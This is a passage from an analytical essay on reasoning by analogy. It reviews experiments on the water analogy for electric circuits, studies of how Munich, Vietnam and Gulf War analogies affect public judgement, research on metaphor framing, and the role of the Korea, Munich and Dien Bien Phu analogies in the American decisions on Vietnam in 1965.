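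To explain this, the researchers looked at how each student had answered questions about combined reservoirs, pumps or loudspeakers. The scores were only .35 for the reservoir group, .42 for the pump group and .32 for the crowd group. Most of the reservoir group did not know that stacked tanks and side-by-side tanks produce different pressures, so they had no correct distinction to apply to batteries. The researchers also suspected that a one-page description was too short to displace the ideas students already had. Similarly, Gick and Holyoak's students often failed to use a story they had just memorised.

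Both explanations are reasonable, but neither explains why the crowd group did so well on batteries when it understood combined loudspeakers no better than the others understood combined tanks. With five to seven people in each group, this could easily be due to chance. Together, the experiments make it likely that some people draw conclusions about electricity from their analogies, but they do not show how many people do or how strong the effect is.

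### Errors about circuits and errors about water

Comparing electricity to flowing water can mislead even someone who understands water perfectly. Collins (1985), in *Component Models Of Physical Systems*, questioned 24 people with no special knowledge of circuits about a battery, a switch and a bulb. Four of them believed that electrons run around the circuit and get a fresh push each time they go through the battery, much as water does in a pump. They were right that the current goes around a loop, but wrong about the inside of the battery, where ions, not electrons, carry the current. Water is also a poor guide to what happens when somebody cuts the circuit, because current doesn't spill from a cut wire as water does from a cut pipe. So it makes more sense to ask which aspects of a circuit the analogy fits than whether electricity is "like water" in general.

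Other errors come from false beliefs about water. In a steady flow through a single pipe, the same amount of water passes every point each second. But in interviews after their experiments, Gentner and Gentner found that even college-educated people thought water flows strongly near its source, weakens as it moves along the pipe and drops sharply at a narrow point. People made the same mistake about circuits, expecting the current to weaken on its way around and to drop most at the resistor. Mapping the analogy carefully doesn't prevent these errors, because a false belief about water carries over to electricity as easily as a true one.

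Engineering students make similar mistakes. Brophy and Schwartz, in *Interactive Analogies*, asked second- and fourth-year electrical engineering students where to put a fuse to protect an expensive flashlight bulb. Many insisted that it had to go between the battery's positive terminal and the bulb, so that the current would reach the fuse first. They were picturing water filling an empty pipe. A circuit is more like a pipe that is already full, where the water starts to move everywhere at once. The fuse therefore works equally well on either side of the bulb. Five of the people Collins questioned made much the same mistake about the switch.

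One person in Brophy and Schwartz's pilot study had always thought that the only way to increase water pressure was to pile up more water. After working with simulations of a circuit and a water system side by side, he realised that he could make his toilet flush better by raising the tank. The reservoir group had needed this same distinction. *Learning physics in context* describes a student who realised, during a class discussion of the Gentners' paper, that they had been getting series and parallel batteries the wrong way round. These are single cases, but they suggest that people can correct their idea of the source if somebody makes them work through it.

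Larger studies of teaching have found mixed results for the water analogy. *Auswirkungen von Analogiemodellen auf den Aufbau konzeptuellen Wissens im Sachunterricht der Grundschule* (Haider and Fölling-Albers, 2020) compared three groups among 254 German third-graders learning about circuits. One group used a water model, one used a crank that drove a propeller through a rubber belt, and one used no model. The same trained teacher taught all three. The two groups with models learned no more overall than the group without one. Six months later, though, the belt group understood better than the water group that a bulb does not use up the current, scoring 1.64 against 1.40 on a scale from 0 to 2. The group without a model scored 1.53. The belt group may have done better than the water group because a belt visibly stays in one piece as it goes around, whereas people talk every day about "consuming"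 water.

Comparing electricity to something more familiar than flowing water may work better. Burde and Wilhelm (2020), in *Teaching electric circuits with a focus on potential differences*, tested a curriculum that compares voltage with differences in air pressure, which children know from bicycle tyres and air mattresses. In a study of 790 students in Frankfurt, students taught with this curriculum outscored conventionally taught students by 0.94 standard deviations, a large effect for a school curriculum. But the new lessons also put voltage ahead of current as the main idea, so the gain cannot be credited to the air-pressure analogy alone.

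Students seem to like the water analogy. *Improving Student Understanding of Electric Circuits Through Real-World Analogies* (Horne, 2025) reports that nearly 80 percent of a group of 50 engineering students found it helpful, and that quiz scores were 12 percent higher with analogies than with traditional teaching. Horne had not yet run a controlled comparison. Students can also find an analogy helpful without understanding it, as the reservoir group's scores suggest.

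### Checking "two obstacles always mean less flow"

The mistake about parallel resistors is a good case for trying the five checks because everyone can agree that it is a mistake. The conclusion carried over from water is that adding a second resistor always reduces the current from the battery, however the resistor is connected.

The causal relation behind this is that narrow pipes hinder water, so two of them must hinder it more than one. That is true if the water has to go through both in turn. It is false if they lie side by side, as the physics of real pipes shows. *The Hydraulic Analogues of Basic Circuits* (2020) uses a long, thin tube as the counterpart of a resistor, and the flow through such a tube follows the Hagen–Poiseuille equation:

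Q = πr⁴ΔP / (8μL)

Here Q is the volume of water that flows through each second, r is the tube's inner radius, L is its length, μ is the water's viscosity and ΔP is the pressure difference between its ends. A second identical tube alongside the first has the same pressure difference across it, so it carries the same flow and the total doubles. Water behaves just as electricity does here. The inference fails the check on the source because the people who predicted less current were wrong about how water flows.

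Looking for counterparts would not have exposed the mistake. Resistors match narrow tubes, voltage matches the pressure difference and current matches the flow, so every part of the faulty relation has a counterpart in the circuit. Listing the differences between water and electricity would not have helped either. Water is wet and electrons carry a charge, but neither fact affects whether a second path increases the flow. Someone could accept the inference after both checks and still be wrong, because they never asked whether it was true of pipes.

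The rival analogy compares electric current to a crowd passing through gates. The faulty rule is that two obstacles always mean less flow. Both predict less current when a second resistor is added in series, but they make opposite predictions when it is added in parallel, so the parallel circuit is the one to test. With one 3-ohm resistor connected, a meter next to the battery reads 2 amperes. If the faulty rule is right, the reading should fall when a second 3-ohm resistor is connected in parallel. If resistors act like gates, it should rise to 4 amperes, and it does.

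## Munich and Vietnam in experiments on public judgement

Nobody can observe how a war would have gone if a government had stayed out of it, but researchers can test whether hearing an analogy changes what people think. "Munich" stands for the 1938 agreement in which Britain and France let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, and for the lesson that giving way to an aggressor leads to a bigger war. "Vietnam" stands for America's long, unpopular and unsuccessful war in Vietnam, and for the lesson that a country should keep out of distant conflicts it may be unable to win.

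People still dispute these lessons. The think tank FPRI (2016) points out that both hawks and doves invoke Vietnam, and that historians still argue about whether the United States could have fought the war more successfully.

Historians often credit analogies with great influence, but they can't observe what would have happened without them. The Los Angeles Times' *Analogies* (1989) describes the political scientist Deborah Larson's work on President Truman, who remarked in 1945 that Stalin was very like Tom Pendergast, the Missouri party boss who had helped Truman into the Senate. Larson thinks the comparison led Truman to believe that Stalin would keep his word and hold free elections in Eastern Europe. She may be right, but nobody can know what Truman would have believed if he had never met Pendergast. Experimenters can come closer to testing an analogy's influence by giving two groups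 the same crisis with different reminders of the past.

These experiments measure different things, which are easy to confuse. In some, people say which policy they would choose. In others, they say what they expect to happen or whether a president has decided well. One of these answers can change without the others changing. For example, someone can admire a president for knowing history without expecting the war to go any better, or expect a war to go badly and still think their country has to fight it.

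### Choosing a policy

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 42 political science undergraduates to play State Department officials and recommend a response to an invented international crisis in which an aggressive neighbour threatened a small democracy. He varied details that should have made no difference. In one version, refugees fled in railway boxcars, the briefing took place in Winston Churchill Hall, and the president came from New York, as Franklin Roosevelt had. In the other, refugees fled in small boats, the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall (named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War), and the president came from Texas, as Lyndon Johnson had.

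Students who read the Second World War details were more likely to recommend force, while those who read the Vietnam details leaned towards staying out. According to the McKinsey Quarterly, none of them recognised the analogy's influence. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) cites the experiment as evidence that a reminder can affect judgement even when people do not consciously see the two cases as similar.

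This makes the result harder to interpret, because students who saw no similarity may not have drawn an analogy at all. Churchill's name could have made boldness seem more attractive without anyone matching the invented aggressor to Hitler or asking what Hitler did next. An irrelevant detail influenced a recommendation either way, but the students carried over a conclusion from the earlier case only if they drew an analogy.

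Gilovich found something similar among people judging a subject they knew well. He had 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rate invented players, and they rated players higher when the descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. In one case, the comparison was only that the player came from a famous professional's home town.

All of these samples were very small, and many psychology experiments with subtle cues have since failed when other researchers repeated them. An invented crisis also has no history, experts or opposition party to inform people's judgement, so a stray detail may influence them more than it would in a real crisis. The study makes it plausible that surface similarity can affect which policy people choose, but it gives little idea of how often this happens or how large the effect is.

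### Two readings of one analogy

In January 1991, hawks openly compared Saddam Hussein with Hitler, while doves warned of another Vietnam. In *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, Spellman and Holyoak (1992) asked 122 students during the first two days of the Gulf War who Bush would be if Hussein were Hitler. The students also named counterparts for Iraq, the United States, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia.

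The researchers' main analysis covered only 42 of the 122 students. They left out students who did not match Iraq with Germany or gave no match for Kuwait, and 41 who gave no match for Bush or the United States. They also left out a few whose answers for Bush or the United States fell outside the main alternatives. The remaining 42 divided as follows.

| | America in 1991 is wartime America | America in 1991 is wartime Britain |
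|---|---|---|
| Bush is Roosevelt | 21 | 2 |
| Bush is Churchill | 6 | 13 |

In 34 of the 42 cases, or 81 percent, students paired the leader with his own country, either Roosevelt with America or Churchill with Britain. The choice affected other matches. Among students who matched America to wartime America, 8 of the 16 who found a match for Saudi Arabia chose Britain. Among those who had matched America to Britain, none of 7 did, and most suggested France. The two readings could support different policies, because Churchill's example favours fighting early and Roosevelt's allows sending arms first.

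Another 76 students first read one of Spellman and Holyoak's four short histories of the war, and the emphasis of the history made a large difference. Among students whose matches for both Bush and America were clear, 11 of those who read the history centred on Roosevelt and America matched Bush to Roosevelt, and 1 matched him to Churchill. Of those who read the history centred on Churchill and Britain, 11 matched Bush to Churchill and 2 to Roosevelt. The other two histories were written to pair Churchill with America or Roosevelt with Britain, but 86 percent of the students who read them still kept leader and country together.

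These results do not show that the analogy changed anyone's opinion of the war, because the students had to accept its main premise before they began. Spellman and Holyoak nevertheless write that it would be no great exaggeration to say the United States "went to war over an analogy", a much larger claim that their experiments do not test.

In *Historical analogies, generational effects, and attitudes toward war*, Schuman and Rieger analysed national surveys from before and during the Gulf War. Whether people thought the Second World War or Vietnam was the more relevant comparison was strongly related to whether they supported the Gulf War. But people who already wanted to fight had good reason to prefer the Second World War comparison, so causation could run either way.

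The same surveys offer some evidence about whether analogies shaped opinion or opinion shaped the choice of analogy. A person's generation had a significant effect on which analogy they chose, but only a weak effect on whether they supported the war. If analogies had determined opinion, the effect on the choice of analogy should have carried through to support for the war. That it barely did fits the suspicion that many people picked an analogy to suit a view they already held. This evidence is not conclusive, because a modest effect of generation on the choice of analogy would have only a small effect on support even if analogies did shape opinion.

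### Predicting what will happen

Ghilani and colleagues tested whether a historical lesson changes what people expect from a real, unresolved situation. They ran four experiments with 1,282 participants in all, mostly Belgian, French and British. In the first two, they compared the lesson of Munich, that leniency led to war, with a rival lesson from the same period, that war resulted from the harsh terms the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany in the Versailles Treaty of 1919.

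Each participant read about one of these events and its supposed lesson. Then, in what looked like a separate study, they read an invented newspaper article that described the American approach to negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme as either conciliatory or uncompromising. Finally, they divided 100 percent among three possible outcomes: Iran would use nuclear energy for civilian purposes, use it for weapons, or give up its nuclear programme. The researchers subtracted the weapons figure from the civilian one, so a higher score meant a more hopeful forecast.

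If people apply the lesson they have just read, Munich readers should be less hopeful about a conciliatory approach and Versailles readers less hopeful about an uncompromising one. Among 132 Belgian students, Versailles readers roughly fit this prediction, averaging about 8 when the Americans were conciliatory and −12 when they were uncompromising. Munich readers hardly distinguished between the two, averaging −12 for the conciliatory approach and −8 for the uncompromising one, and the overall pattern was not statistically significant. Among 392 British participants, the lesson made almost no difference. They were more hopeful about a conciliatory approach than an uncompromising one by about 7 points after reading about Munich and about 6 points after reading about Versailles.

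The third experiment concerned Italy's part in the campaign against the Islamic State. All participants read about American airstrikes on Al Qaeda in 1998. Some were then told that the strikes had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001, and others that they had prevented something worse. Ghilani and colleagues report that the first group expected less from the Italian intervention, with adjusted averages of −9.6 against −5.3, a significant difference. Which account participants were given did not affect how likely they thought a terrorist attack in Italy was.

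However, the paper's table of unadjusted averages has the groups the other way round, at −4.9 for people who read that the strikes had provoked the attacks and −13.1 for the others. The adjustment was for people's prior expectations, which were almost equal in the two groups, so it should not have reversed the order. A labelling mistake in the table seems the most likely explanation. If the table is right, the one experiment with a significant overall effect found the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

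In the fourth experiment, 397 participants read about Kosovo's independence referendum of 1991 before predicting what would follow Catalonia's in 2017. Some read that the Kosovo referendum had been the main trigger for the later violence, while others read that it had played only a minor part. The two groups' predictions did not differ. The researchers suggest that even a minor role may have been enough to make people pessimistic. In that case, both groups would have been affected equally, and comparing them would not have shown the effect.

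When Ghilani and colleagues pooled all four experiments, the average effect was d = −0.08. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and the minus sign means that predictions moved in the direction of the lesson. An effect this small could easily be zero. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the group whose lesson implied a bad outcome would predict a worse outcome than a random person from the other group about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

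Among participants who knew less about the current situation, the effect was d = −0.24, or about 57 percent by the same calculation. Among those who knew more, it was 0.06, which is in the opposite direction and indistinguishable from zero. Even the larger effect is uncertain, because its range of plausible values just included zero when the researchers allowed the true effect to differ between experiments.

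Participants in the first experiment also said whether they approved of the American approach, and those in the fourth said whether they approved of future investment in Catalonia. The lesson had no effect on either answer. Where a lesson shifted people's expectations, there is little sign that it also changed what they wanted done.

### Would Munich have been a good guide to Iran?

Munich and Versailles make a convenient test for the five checks because people draw opposite lessons from them. One conclusion drawn from Munich is that a conciliatory agreement would lead Iran to build nuclear weapons. It assumes a causal relation in which concessions persuade an aggressor that nobody will resist and leave him better able to go further. This is at least partly true of Munich itself. The agreement deprived Czechoslovakia of its border defences, and Hitler occupied most of the rest of the country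 less than six months later. But he had wanted to expand well before Munich, so the concession better explains why he was able to expand than why he wanted to.

Some parts of this relation have counterparts in the Iranian case. Relief from sanctions was a concession, and it gave Iran more money. But people disagreed about whether Iran's leaders were determined to build a weapon, so the most important counterpart remained unknown. The relation is also weaker in this case because the 2015 agreement limited how much uranium Iran could enrich and let inspectors check, whereas Munich gave up territory for little more than promises.

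The rival analogy is Versailles, which implies that harsh treatment would have made a weapon more likely. One way to choose between the two is to check whether Iran broke the agreement's limits while it was receiving the benefits or only after losing them. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits until the United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began openly exceeding them in 2019. This counts against the Munich prediction, at least for those years. It supports Versailles only weakly, because a government waiting for the limits to expire would also have complied at first.

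### Approving of a president's decision

Politicians who use a historical analogy usually state its lesson. Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, ran three experiments with 4,444 Americans in which an imaginary president did this during crises set in 2030. In one crisis, China invaded Taiwan, and the president proposed a strong military response. Some participants read only about the decision, while others also read that the president had compared the situation with Munich and warned that letting China keep Taiwan would encourage it to take more.

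Other scenarios used other pairs of events. The president cited the Cuban Missile Crisis to justify blockading a Chinese base in Panama, and the Bosnian War to justify protecting the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. In a nuclear crisis with Iran, the president cited either Vietnam or the Philippine–American War as a reason not to overthrow the government, and ordered a limited strike instead. The president's policy was the same whether or not a participant read the analogy.

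On average, an analogy raised the share of participants who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. The effect was respectable for a few sentences of text, and it generally held for both Democrats and Republicans. But participants who read no analogy were given no justification at all, so the comparison cannot show how much of the effect came from the analogy itself and how much from giving any reason.

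The third experiment dealt with this by adding two more versions of the Taiwan crisis. In one, the president's gut feeling was that China had expansionist goals and that giving up Taiwan would embolden it. In the other, experts from the Defense and State Departments reached the same conclusion from experience. The Munich analogy was more persuasive than gut feeling, but Blair and colleagues found no significant difference between Munich and the experts. Fewer than 400 people read each version on average, so a difference of a few points could easily have gone undetected. Still, there is no sign that history persuades people in a way that expert advice does not. The published version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), adds that appeals to experts influence opinion through similar routes.

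The largest effect was on opinions of the president. Positive views of the president's qualities, such as competence, intelligence and knowledge of history, rose by 14.2 points. Belief that the policy would succeed rose by 7.8 points, and belief that its benefits would exceed its costs rose by 5.8 points. An analogy may therefore help a politician partly for reasons that have little to do with the crisis. A president who mentions 1938 appears to have thought about the matter, and people may trust the decision more for that reason, whether or not 1938 is a good guide to Taiwan.

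Expected success is a prediction, and it rose on average across all participants in Blair and colleagues' experiment, whereas Ghilani and colleagues found no reliable average effect. The results may differ because the president in Blair and colleagues' experiment named the analogy, stated its lesson and recommended a policy that followed from it, so participants could accept the conclusion without doing any mapping themselves. Ghilani and colleagues presented the lesson and the current events as unrelated, which left any mapping to the participants.

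Vietnam was less persuasive than Munich in these experiments. Neither it nor the Philippine–American War significantly increased approval. Blair and colleagues think this is because both wars were used to argue against overthrowing Iran's government, which did not directly support the strike that the president had ordered. That is plausible, and if it is right, the result is weak evidence about whether Vietnam is a weaker analogy in general. In a debate about whether to intervene at all, the Vietnam analogy would directly support staying out.

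These participants judged a decision the president had already made, rather than choosing a policy themselves. A 7.4-point rise in approval therefore does not show that Munich would persuade 7.4 percent of people to choose war over sanctions if they were offered both. The rise may still be politically useful, since a leader who has already decided on a policy needs public approval more than advice.

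### Beasts and viruses

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky reported a larger effect from a single word than the few points by which a president's whole argument from history moved opinion. They gave people a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. One version called crime a beast ravaging the city and the other called it a virus, but the text was otherwise identical. When asked what Addison should do, 71 percent of those who had read "beast" proposed stronger enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 54 percent of those who had read "virus". Those who had read "virus" were more inclined to look for causes and propose social reforms.

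When asked what had influenced them, most participants pointed to the crime statistics and hardly any to the metaphor. In this they resembled Gilovich's students, but this experiment gives better evidence that people were reasoning from the comparison. The effect disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report or when people only thought about the word beforehand. If "beast" had worked by putting people in an aggressive mood, thinking about it beforehand should have been enough. The metaphor seems instead to have affected how people understood the information that followed.

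Gerard Steen and colleagues did not find the effect in the four experiments they reported in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a version of the report with no metaphor. The original study had lacked one, so nobody could tell whether "beast" had increased support for enforcement or "virus" had reduced it. In two of the experiments, they also asked people for their preferences before they read the report. Reading it increased people's support for enforcement, whether it called crime a beast, a virus or neither.

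Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. They argued that public opinion about crime had shifted since their first experiments, so the answer options no longer separated people as they once had. After rechecking how people understood the measures, they ran two new experiments and found that the metaphors still had an influence. This is a fair explanation of how a study could miss a real effect. But if detecting the effect depends on matching the questions to current opinion, it is a poor basis for predicting how a word will influence an actual debate.

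Stephen Flusberg and colleagues, including Thibodeau, reviewed the wider research in *The Psychology of Framing* (2024) and concluded that framing can be powerful but that its effects are not inevitable. They argue that people often respond sensibly to a change of wording, because different words convey different information. Calling crime a virus, for example, suggests that it spreads and has a treatable cause. A listener who accepts that suggestion may be mistaken but is not being irrational.

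The effect of metaphor looks more modest when many experiments are combined. A 2002 meta-analysis by Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard found that metaphors changed attitudes only slightly more than literal wording did, with a correlation of about 0.07. Whether a person had read the metaphor would explain about half of one percent of the variation in their attitudes.

Political framing in general has a larger effect than that, partly because it includes much more than metaphor. One newspaper might describe a demonstration as free speech and another as a threat to public order, which gives readers different considerations as well as different words. Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner pooled 138 experiments in *Real, but Limited* (2022) and found medium-sized effects on political attitudes but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects shrank when people met competing frames.

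In most of these experiments, people met one analogy and heard no argument against it, but in 1991 Americans heard both the Munich and Vietnam analogies for months. Shulman and colleagues (2025) point out that sceptical audiences can reject an analogy by stressing the differences between the two cases. Opponents of a policy are usually willing to point out those differences. An analogy therefore probably has a larger effect in an experiment without an opposing side than it would in a public argument.

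### What people already know

People can know a lot about the source and little about the target, or the reverse, and the two kinds of knowledge seem to matter differently. Most of the students whom Spellman and Holyoak left out had given matches that were incomplete or did not fit the history. For people who know little about the 1930s, "Munich" may mean little more than weakness. Whoever tells them the history can also largely decide which roles they assign, as the four short histories showed.

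People who already understand a situation may be less swayed by an analogy. Ghilani and colleagues suggest that such people have other grounds for a prediction and so need the analogy less. The evidence is only suggestive. The researchers first noticed the pattern while exploring the results from the Belgian students, then confirmed it among the British participants in a preplanned analysis. But the lesson's effect on the less informed British participants was not significant on its own, and part of the pattern came from well-informed participants, who leaned towards the opposite of what the lesson implied.

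The measure of knowledge was also rather loose. In the first three experiments, people rated their own knowledge and their interest in the news, and these ratings may reflect confidence as much as understanding. The fourth included a true-or-false test of the facts about Catalonia, but the analogy affected neither the better nor the worse informed. The researchers did not assign knowledge at random, so people who follow the news may also differ in education, age or stubbornness, any of which could explain why an analogy influences them less.

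Blair and colleagues compared many kinds of participant and found almost no differences in the effects. Their scenarios were set in the future, so nobody could know much about the target beyond what the experimenters had told them, which may be why the effects were so uniform. The future setting also makes their experiments a closer match for an unprecedented danger, where even well-informed people have little specific knowledge they could use to question a confident comparison.

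It is uncertain whether these findings apply to officials. Ghilani and colleagues suggest that very knowledgeable people may also rely heavily on analogies, since political scientists have often found policymakers doing so. They looked for this in all four experiments and found no sign of it, but few of their participants are likely to have been experts. Blair and colleagues expect their results to hold for elites, citing research in which experiments usually gave similar results with leaders and the public. But officials also have staff, secret reports and colleagues who favour other comparisons. In 1965, American officials deciding what to do in Vietnam argued over comparisons with Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu.

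## Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu in the American decisions of 1965

At the start of 1965, South Vietnam's government was losing to the Viet Cong, communist-led guerrillas supported by North Vietnam. In January the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote to President Johnson that he and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, saw no real hope in the present policy (*Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, 1965). Over the next few months Johnson ordered regular bombing of the North and sent the first combat troops. By late June there were about 70,000 Americans in South Vietnam, and McNamara wanted about 100,000 more.

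Johnson described five options to the National Security Council on 27 July. He could bomb the North with the full strength of the Strategic Air Command, withdraw, or keep the troops at their present level and go on losing ground. He could also put the country on a war footing, with a large request to Congress and a call-up of the reserves. He chose the fifth option, which was to give his commanders the men they wanted without mobilising the country.

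In the months before that decision, his advisers had argued from three earlier events. In Korea, American-led troops drove back a communist invasion of the South in 1950, but China entered the war when those troops advanced towards its border. After three years and more than 36,000 American deaths, the war ended close to where it had begun. Munich was the usual example of the danger of giving way to an aggressor. At Dien Bien Phu, a valley in northern Vietnam, the communist-led independence movement, the Viet Minh, defeated a besieged French garrison in May 1954, and France gave up the war within three months.

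### Six tasks for an analogy

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong made these decisions the standard case for studying analogies in foreign policy. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) writes the argument from analogy as AX:BX::AY:BY and applies this formula to a remark by Henry Cabot Lodge, whom Johnson was sending back to Saigon as ambassador. Lodge compared staying out of Vietnam to Western "indolence at Munich" and said it risked a third world war. A, the source, is appeasement in 1938, and B, the target, is appeasement in Vietnam. X, the feature they share, is Western indolence, and Y, the feature carried over, is a world war. The formula shows what Lodge inferred but does not explain why indolence should lead to war.

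Khong argues that analogies help decision makers with six tasks. The first three are defining the situation, assessing the stakes and finding a response. The other three are ways to evaluate that response: predicting its chance of success, judging whether it is morally right and identifying its dangers. The three analogies of 1965 led to roughly the following conclusions.

| Task | Korea | Munich | Dien Bien Phu |
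|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | A communist North is attacking a separate South | An aggressor is finding out whether anyone will resist | A Western army is fighting a nationalist revolution |
| Stakes | Further attacks elsewhere | A world war | Less than a long war would cost |
| Response | Send troops to defend the South | Resist early | Cut losses and negotiate |
| Chance that fighting succeeds | Good, at a price | Good, if it starts soon enough | Poor |
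| Morality of fighting | Right, because it defends a victim | Right, because appeasement is shameful | Doubtful, because France wanted a colony back |
| Main danger | China enters if the war moves north | Delay makes the war bigger | Stalemate, casualties and division at home |

An official could accept some of these answers and reject others. George Ball, the under secretary of state and the main opponent of sending more troops, relied heavily on the French defeat, but he told Johnson that he did not think America was in a bad moral position.

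### Did the analogies shape the choice?

Khong argues that leaders use analogies to decide what to do as well as to justify their decisions. Part of his evidence is that officials used analogies in private. A president may mention Munich in a speech only to win votes, but that motive is weaker in a secret meeting. Khong therefore counted public and private uses separately. He also interviewed Ball, Bundy, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and others who had taken part in the decisions.

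The Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*, from the White House on 21 July, contain several of these private uses of analogies. Ball asked whether the Viet Cong might avoid battle, as they had against the French. He showed Johnson a chart relating casualties in Korea to public support for that war. Johnson asked whether leaving Vietnam would be like leaving Korea, and Lodge brought up Munich. Such private uses make it hard to dismiss the analogies as material for speeches. But Lodge may have used Munich to persuade his colleagues, just as a president would use it to persuade voters.

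Khong's better argument explains Johnson's choice by comparing the lessons of each analogy with all his options, including those he rejected. Munich weighs against withdrawal, but it gives no reason to prefer 100,000 more soldiers to an all-out bombing campaign, since both are ways of resisting. Korea supports both halves of Johnson's policy. American troops had saved South Korea, which was a reason to send troops to South Vietnam. China had entered the war when those troops moved into North Korea, which was a reason to leave North Vietnam's government in place and limit the bombing.

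Officials certainly worried about the second half. Before Johnson joined the meeting on 21 July, McNamara said that the American build-up might make the North expect an invasion, and that American actions had to show otherwise. The Pentagon's own history of the war, in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online (National Archives Site)*, describes the same concern that bombing and troops together might look like preparation for an invasion. *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) uses Korea to explain both why America intervened and how it fought. *Washington Deterred* considers the fear of Chinese intervention excessive, and blames it on Johnson and McNamara's felt need to "avoid another Korea". A critic who thinks the analogy did harm may well exaggerate its influence, but has no reason to exaggerate how sensible it was.

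### Or did they only justify it?

The opposing view is that leaders first decide what they want and then look for a past event that supports it. In *Parallels, prescience and the past*, Mumford (2015) argues that this has become more common since the September 2001 attacks. Supporters of the Iraq war compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, while opponents compared the war to Vietnam, and each side found the history that suited its politics. Mumford's examples come mostly from later wars, so they show that leaders can use analogies this way, but not that Johnson's advisers did.

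More direct evidence comes from 1965, starting with the timing. On 17 July, four days before the meeting at which Ball and Lodge traded analogies, McNamara's deputy cabled him that Johnson currently intended to approve the troops. On the morning of the 21st, before Johnson arrived, McNamara was planning a statement to the American people within a week, and Bundy suggested that Rusk follow the president's speech with a declaration of "total unanimity". Johnson then asked repeatedly for alternatives and gave Ball the afternoon to present one. He may have sincerely wanted one, but his advisers were acting as though the matter was largely settled.

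The officials also gave reasons that required no analogy. In March John McNaughton, one of McNamara's assistant secretaries, had weighted America's aims in Vietnam as 70 percent avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20 percent keeping the territory out of Chinese hands and 10 percent a freer life for the South Vietnamese. Johnson asked Ball whether other countries would call America a paper tiger if it broke "the word of three presidents". Johnson later wrote, in *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, that most of the men in the room worried more about the results of pulling out than about the dangers Ball described. A government this concerned about its reputation might well send troops even without the memory of Korea.

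Johnson's advisers were not especially confident, either. McNamara and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that 75,000 men would only let America "lose slowly instead of rapidly". They would probably have sounded more hopeful if Korea had persuaded them that fighting would succeed. Bundy, who supported sending troops, rejected Johnson's comparison between leaving Korea and leaving Vietnam. "It is not analogous," he said, because Korea had a status quo and Vietnam did not. He was answering a question about withdrawal, so he might still have thought Korea a good guide to fighting, but he was willing to drop the analogy when it did not suit him.

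Other motives can also explain the restraint. Wilson Quarterly's *Misadventure Revisited* describes American policy since the Korean War as an attempt to prevent a communist takeover in Indochina while avoiding a major war in Asia. Sending troops while limiting the war against the North was an obvious compromise between those aims. Johnson also had a reason not to mobilise, because he wanted to protect his health and welfare programmes. Korea explains that choice poorly, since Truman called up the reserves and declared a national emergency during the Korean War. Khong's supporters could reply that mobilising might have alarmed China, or that Washington wanted to avoid a major Asian war largely because it had just fought one in Korea. The second reply seems right, but it makes Korea a less direct cause than Khong's argument requires.

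Khong has insisted that his argument be judged by whether it explains how America fought in Vietnam, and in *The Agent–Structure Debate and America's Vietnam Options*, Khong (2002) complains that his critic Gavan Duffy did not judge it that way. Rivalry with the communist powers might explain why America fought at all without explaining why it fought as it did.

The documents show which analogies officials knew, when they used them and who objected, but not what Johnson would have done if the Korean War had never happened. Johnson's aide Jack Valenti took the notes of 21 July by hand, and they compress a long argument into a few pages. Johnson also met McNamara and Rusk privately before the afternoon session, and the Office of the Historian's editors found no other record of what they said. The analogy with Korea probably helped to set the limits of the war, but the decision to fight had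 enough other causes that Johnson might have made it without any analogy.

### Ball and Bundy on the French defeat

Ball had worked with the French during their war. In an interview held by Columbia University, he recalled that this helped convince him America could never win, because Vietnam was vital to the other side and peripheral to the United States. On 1 July 1965, Ball (1965) argued in *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam* that nobody had shown that a Western army of any size could win a guerrilla war in the jungle among people who refused to cooperate with it. He added that once America took heavy casualties, it could not stop without humiliation, and he proposed accepting a compromise before that happened.

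The day before, Bundy had sent Johnson a memorandum subtitled "A Useful Analogy?". The memorandum, *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (Digital History, 1965), sets out the military position in each war.

| | France, 1953 | United States, June 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside forces and their auxiliaries | 245,000 | 70,000 |
| Local allied forces | 225,000 | 250,000 |
| Total | 470,000 | 320,000 |
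| Enemy | 350,000 | up to 194,000 |
| Allied soldiers per enemy | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The American position looks better, but the enemy figure leaves out North Vietnam's regular army of more than 300,000, which Bundy said remained in the background. If a quarter of that army had gone south, the ratio would have fallen to about 1.2, below the French one. Another 100,000 Americans would only have brought it back to 1.6. Johnson saw the difficulty and asked Wheeler why Ho Chi Minh, the North's leader, would not match each American reinforcement. Wheeler answered that larger enemy units would be easier to destroy.

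Most of Bundy's memorandum concerns politics. He argued that France was trying to restore colonial rule, whereas America was helping a people who had asked for help. French governments were unstable, the war was unpopular, and the National Assembly never let conscripts serve in it. Bundy wrote that France could have replaced its losses at Dien Bien Phu, but Paris "lacked the will". He described America as politically strong and generally united, and concluded that the two situations were not fundamentally analogous.

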